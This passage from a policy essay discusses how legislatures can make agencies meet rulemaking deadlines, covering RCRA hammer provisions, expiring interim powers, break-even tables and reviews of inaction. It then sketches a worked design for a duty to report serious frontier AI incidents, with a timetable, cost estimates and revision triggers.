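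Agencies miss deadlines partly because missing them has few consequences. Someone harmed by the delay can sue, and a date in the statute makes it easier to win, but a judge can only order the agency to act by a new date. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Doherty, 2019) points to two other constraints, a rule's political feasibility and the agency's capacity to write it. A frontier AI rule could face both, since it would have powerful opponents and need scarce expertise.

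Hurried rules may also be worse and more likely to lose in court. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies use interim final rules, which bind companies before the public has commented, more often when they face deadlines. Judges do not accept a deadline alone as a reason to skip prior public comment, although they have allowed agencies to skip it when the deadline was very tight and the statute complicated. If an agency misjudges this, a court can strike down its rule. Congress can remove that risk by authorising interim final rules in the statute. It can also limit the analysis to what the agency can do properly in the time, since a rule that only requires fifteen companies to fill in a form does not need a two-year study.

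The deadline has to cover the reviewers as well. Ketcham-Colwill (2015) describes OIRA review as marked by "indefinite delay", despite the time limits in the executive order. The deadline should also require a decision, because a study can be finished on time and still leave the decision open, as the British copyright studies did.

### Default rules

Congress tried something stronger in 1984, after a long dispute with the EPA over hazardous waste. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 had given the agency 18 months to write the main rules, but it did not issue them until 1980 to 1983, some under court order. *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991) adds that a political favouritism scandal involving senior officials had by then given Congress further reason to distrust the agency.

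The 1984 amendments contained 76 deadlines. Eight of them came with a "hammer", a default that would take effect if the EPA missed the date. For many wastes, the default was a ban on land disposal, and for small businesses that produced hazardous waste, it was a set of requirements Congress had written.

GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports that by April 1988 the EPA had completed three of the four tasks whose hammer deadlines had passed, compared with 24 of 62 tasks (39 percent) with ordinary deadlines. The fourth task was to decide 150 petitions from companies that wanted their waste exempted from the controls. The EPA decided 147 in time, and the hammer ended the temporary exemptions of the other three.

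Four cases are weak evidence that hammers work. If hammers made no difference and the EPA had a 39 percent chance of completing each task, it would complete at least three of the four about one time in six. The later record is more convincing. The EPA (1990) announced the last of its five land disposal rules on 8 May 1990, the date the law had set.

Statutory hammers, which take effect if an agency misses a deadline, probably work because they change who gains from delay. A company that would normally be happy to wait for a rule wants it finished if the alternative is a ban. Congress used a milder hammer for food labels in 1990. If the Food and Drug Administration did not issue final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become binding. *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill, 1995) found that this pushed the agency to settle the main issues and strengthened its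 position against the food industry and the rest of the executive branch. An agency writing AI rules would need the same protection so that White House reviewers could not stop a rule by delaying their review.

Work without a deadline suffers, however. The EPA thought about half of the country's 5,000 hazardous waste facilities might be leaking, but Congress had set no deadline for cleaning them up, and the agency prioritized tasks that had one. GAO warned that the cleanup could last until 2025. The labelling hammer also led officials at the Food and Drug Administration to neglect other duties and arguably left them too little time for some scientific questions.

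In 1993 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, called hammers "often counterproductive" and said Congress should rely on lawsuits instead. If Congress insisted on a default, ACUS wanted it to specify the terms and fund the work, and not to let an agency's own proposal take effect automatically. This is good advice, because officials would not yet have corrected the proposal in response to comments, and an agency that liked its first draft could get it adopted by doing nothing.

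A default can also be too harsh to be credible. The EPA could postpone the land disposal ban for up to two years where companies had nowhere to treat their waste, and its *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1992) extended one of the dates again, to May 1993. If Congress barred the release of new frontier models until an agency had written testing rules, developers would ask Congress for a delay and would probably get it. EU legislators have already postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. A modest default that legislators can accept puts more pressure on an agency than a drastic one they are sure to postpone.

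### Interim powers that expire

A government can also act first under a temporary power and complete the full assessment later. This reduces harm during the study and lets officials learn from how the rule works in practice. But they may never complete the assessment. The 1976 waste law allowed facilities that were already operating in November 1980 to continue under general "interim" standards until the EPA decided on their permits. More than seven years later, most still had interim status. The EPA had made final decisions on only 136 of 323 operating land disposal sites and 55 of 204 incinerators.

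An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to renew a rule. Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, and most of its temporary powers lapsed two years later. But by then the emergency had eased and ministers no longer needed most of them. A risk from AI might still be growing when a temporary rule expired, and opponents could end the rule by blocking a single renewal vote. An agency that disliked the rule could also end it by never finishing the assessment. The statute can guard against this by keeping the rule in force until the assessment is finished and having an outside auditor write it if the agency is late.

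Expiry also suits costly rules better than inexpensive ones. A ban on releasing a model costs a lot each month, so its supporters should have to justify renewing it. A reporting duty costs little, so a legislature could reasonably let it continue unless somebody makes the case for repeal.

### Break-even tables and the cost of doing nothing

When officials cannot defend a probability, the law could require them to publish a break-even table covering several sizes of disaster and describe at least one extreme scenario. The scenario makes officials look beyond the usual range of outcomes, because that range can be badly misleading. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with American share prices. Between 1871 and 2021, their largest monthly rise was 50 percent and their largest monthly fall was 26 percent, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict extremes of about 16 and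 15 percent.

No government seems to require exactly this combination. As with the security rules after 2001, officials could make almost any rule pass by choosing a terrible enough disaster. A scrutiny body could limit this by fixing the same disaster sizes in advance for every AI rule. It could also fail any table that came without evidence that the rule would work. Opponents of a rule should likewise have to give a number and a reason when they claim that developers will move abroad.

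The "do nothing" option needs the same treatment. An assessment could give the expected cost of each month's delay. If a rule has yearly benefits B and yearly costs C, postponing it by m months loses

(m / 12) × (B − C)

The imaginary testing rule costs $1 billion a year. If it prevents $1.42 billion of expected harm a year, a six-month delay causes a net loss of $210 million. If weaker tests prevent only $568 million a year, the same delay saves a net $216 million. An honest estimate can therefore support waiting, and officials should show both results when they do not know how well the tests work.

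GAO's audit contains the figures needed to estimate the cost of inaction. The EPA thought about 800 waste facilities might end up in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned sites, if their owners did not deal with the contamination. It expected Superfund to spend up to $22.7 billion on roughly 2,500 sites, or about $9 million each. At that average, leaving the 800 facilities alone could have cost the public about $7 billion.

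An assessment that shows only next year's risk also hides how much small yearly risks add up over the life of a policy. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a yearly chance of one in a million, which comes to about 5 percent over 50,000 years. For AI the relevant period is much shorter, but a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 still becomes about 1 percent in a decade.

### Repeals and emergencies

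When a government repeals or postpones a rule, it should have to count the protection that people lose as well as the money that companies save. American courts already enforce part of this principle. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that an agency withdrawing a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts had to justify the change under the same legal standard as a new rule. The October 2025 memorandum on repeals and the EU's lighter procedure for targeted amendments both move away from this principle.

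Equal scrutiny could protect bad rules, particularly ones a government adopted in a hurry. It would be unfair to let ministers impose a duty after a week's work but require a year of analysis to remove it. The test for repeal should be no stricter than the test the rule itself had to pass. A legislature that has run out of time, as the EU had with its high-risk duties, can adopt a short postponement as an emergency measure and assess any permanent cuts separately.

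Emergencies need a faster route. The European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission define urgency and record who asked for each exemption from assessment, on what grounds, and who granted it. Under the Commission's new rules, the documents that replace an assessment must define the problem, set out the chosen measures and assess their main effects. The Commission had also promised a summary of stakeholders' views, but left it out of the required contents listed in its April 2026 communication.

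The complainants in the European Ombudsman's cases asked that these documents also list what information is missing. Adding this would take almost no effort and would help whoever assesses the rule later know where to look. The complainants also wanted to limit urgency to defined situations such as natural disasters and public health emergencies. That list would need an entry for AI, since a government may have to act within days if criminals find a way around a model's safeguards. They also noticed a conflict of interest in the Commission's procedure, because the commissioner for implementation and simplification grants the exemptions and nobody takes over when the proposal is that commissioner's own.

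Assessing a rule after it takes effect has a poor reputation because officials rarely find fault with a rule they have just adopted. The analysis of American airport scanners is a good example. Giving the rule an expiry date also helps here, as does having someone other than those officials assess it. If the US Commerce Department had followed this procedure when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it would have published a page of reasons that day and an assessment within a few months. Other developers would then have known what might trigger the next restriction.

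### When nobody proposes a rule

All of these devices apply only after a government has proposed a rule or a legislature has ordered one. *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* (Livermore and Revesz, 2013) proposes that OIRA examine inaction as well. Anyone in the United States can petition an agency to make a rule, and OIRA would review petitions that agencies had denied or left unanswered. It would not search for neglected problems on its own, so agencies would keep control of their priorities.

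HuffPost's *Scrutinizing Inaction* argues for reviewing agency inaction, using the case of coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations. The EPA received a petition to regulate coal ash in early 2004, and the petition was still pending in December 2008, when a storage pond burst at Kingston, Tennessee. Review might have prevented the spill, but this is far from certain, because the EPA would still have had to write a rule and the owners would have needed time to comply.

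Companies might also use petitions to get what they want. Walters (2019) traced every rulemaking petition to three agencies between 2000 and 2016 and found that businesses may take part more than public interest groups and individuals do, but found little evidence that they had captured the process. Courts can already review an agency's refusal to act, though they seldom overrule it. Shapiro's *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law* argues that judges should demand more detailed explanations for these refusals. That would help petitioners without giving OIRA any new work.

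A petition must go to an agency, and no US agency is clearly responsible for the dangers of advanced AI. Livermore's later proposal for the Institute for Law & AI, a "Catastrophic Risk Review", is broader for this reason. The president would start the review by executive order. OIRA would lead a group of agencies, invite public comments and look for measures worth their cost, including rules, research funding and new legislation. After clearing the backlog of neglected risks, the group would update its work regularly.

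Livermore cites two precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent about a dozen prompt letters, and the most successful urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, agencies had to review their existing rules by set dates and came up with several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that both exercises may have taken staff away from more valuable work. He also describes OIRA as badly overstretched and would give it the review only with extra money.

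Phillips-Robins would instead make each relevant agency send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability and size of catastrophic risks in its field, and proposals for reducing them. However, agencies might write these plans as a formality. By his own account, this happened to the annual planning they already have to do for OIRA, which has little effect on their priorities.

More reports could therefore worsen the inaction they are meant to fix. To avoid this, the law should allow agencies to make rules without waiting for a plan or a review. It should also require someone to accept each recommendation or publish reasons for refusing it within a fixed time. The EU already has a weak version of this duty, because the Commission must give reasons when it declines a formal request from the European Parliament for legislation. Even with such a duty, a president who opposes AI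 rules can refuse every recommendation by giving reasons. Reviews of inaction are much more useful when a government has neglected an issue than when it has decided not to act.

### A worked example: reporting serious incidents

The following design for a duty to report serious frontier AI incidents is an illustration, and a legislature could change its dates and thresholds. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it is cheap and produces evidence for later decisions.

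The legislature would write a complete but simple duty into the Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have 72 hours to report any event in which a model contributed to a death or serious injury, entered someone else's computers without permission, or escaped its developer's controls. A regulator would then have 16 weeks to replace this wording with something better.

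| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1–5 | The regulator publishes a short assessment and a draft rule |
| Weeks 6–10 | The public comments |
| Weeks 11–12 | The scrutiny body gives its opinion; if it is late, the regulator goes ahead without it |
| Weeks 13–16 | The regulator issues the final rule |
| Week 17 | If there is no final rule, the wording in the Act takes effect |
| 18 months after the duty starts | The regulator publishes a full assessment |
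| 3 years after the duty starts | The duty expires unless the legislature renews it |

The default wording is crude and would cover some trivial events, such as a model opening a file it should have left alone. But the result would be some unnecessary paperwork, which developers and the legislature could tolerate for a few months. Developers would also have a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

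The short assessment would cover only a few questions: how many companies the duty applies to, how long a report takes, which other laws already require one, and whether voluntary reporting would work as well. It would also describe what happens under the "do nothing" option. If serious incidents occur twice a month, officials would miss seven or eight during the 16 weeks alone.

Suppose fifteen developers each spend $500,000 a year on reporting and the regulator spends $2.5 million, for a total of $10 million. The break-even table would look like this:

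| Loss from one incident | How often the duty must prevent one |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Once in 10 years |
| $1 billion | Once in 100 years |
| $142 billion (10,000 deaths) | Once in 14,200 years |

Nobody could show that the reporting duty would fail the test in the last row, so the regulator should have to justify it using the tests in the first two rows. A report prevents losses only if someone acts on it, so the accompanying scenario would have to explain how that would happen. For example, it could describe an AI agent that breaks into one company's network and a warning that lets other companies close the same gap. The regulator should also accept reports from victims, since developers may be slow to notice an attack, as OpenAI allegedly was in the Hugging Face case.

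Each report would state when the incident began, how and when the developer discovered it, which safeguards failed, what harm followed and whether the developer had released the model. It would also give how much the developer's models were used and how many hours of activity the developer monitored, so that officials could compare developers fairly. The regulator would keep the full reports confidential and publish counts and redacted summaries twice a year.

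Any of four events would trigger an earlier revision: a death involving a covered model, two serious incidents that the definition failed to cover, a year in which officials judged more than half of the reports trivial, or reporting costs above twice the estimate. The regulator would then have 60 days to propose a change or publish its reasons for not proposing one. If the full assessment were late, the national auditor would write it, and the duty would stay in force until the legislature had voted on the result. Proposals to weaken the duty would have to go through the same steps as proposals to strengthen it.

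In Britain, the duty would need an Act of Parliament, and the bill would need a full impact assessment whatever its cost. The later regulations would fall below the £10 million threshold, so the Act would have to require the short assessment. The Act should also fix the starting date, because British Acts often leave this to ministers, who sometimes never bring a provision into force.

The EU already requires reporting on models that pose systemic risk, with most of the detail in its voluntary code of practice. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, the AI Act lets it impose common rules instead, which could set the deadlines and contents of reports. Adding an automatic default or an expiry date would require amending the Act, and no timetable can bind Parliament and the Council while they negotiate.

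In the United States, Congress could build the design into the FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents, but the same text would need to remove three procedural obstacles. OIRA's usual 90-day review would take up most of the 16 weeks. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires separate White House approval, after two rounds of public notice, before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions. President Trump's order would also call for repealing ten existing rules in exchange. Congress can exempt the duty from all three, and the default would take effect in week 17 even if OIRA were still reviewing the final rule. An administration that disliked the duty could still decline to enforce it, so the statute should also let state attorneys general sue.
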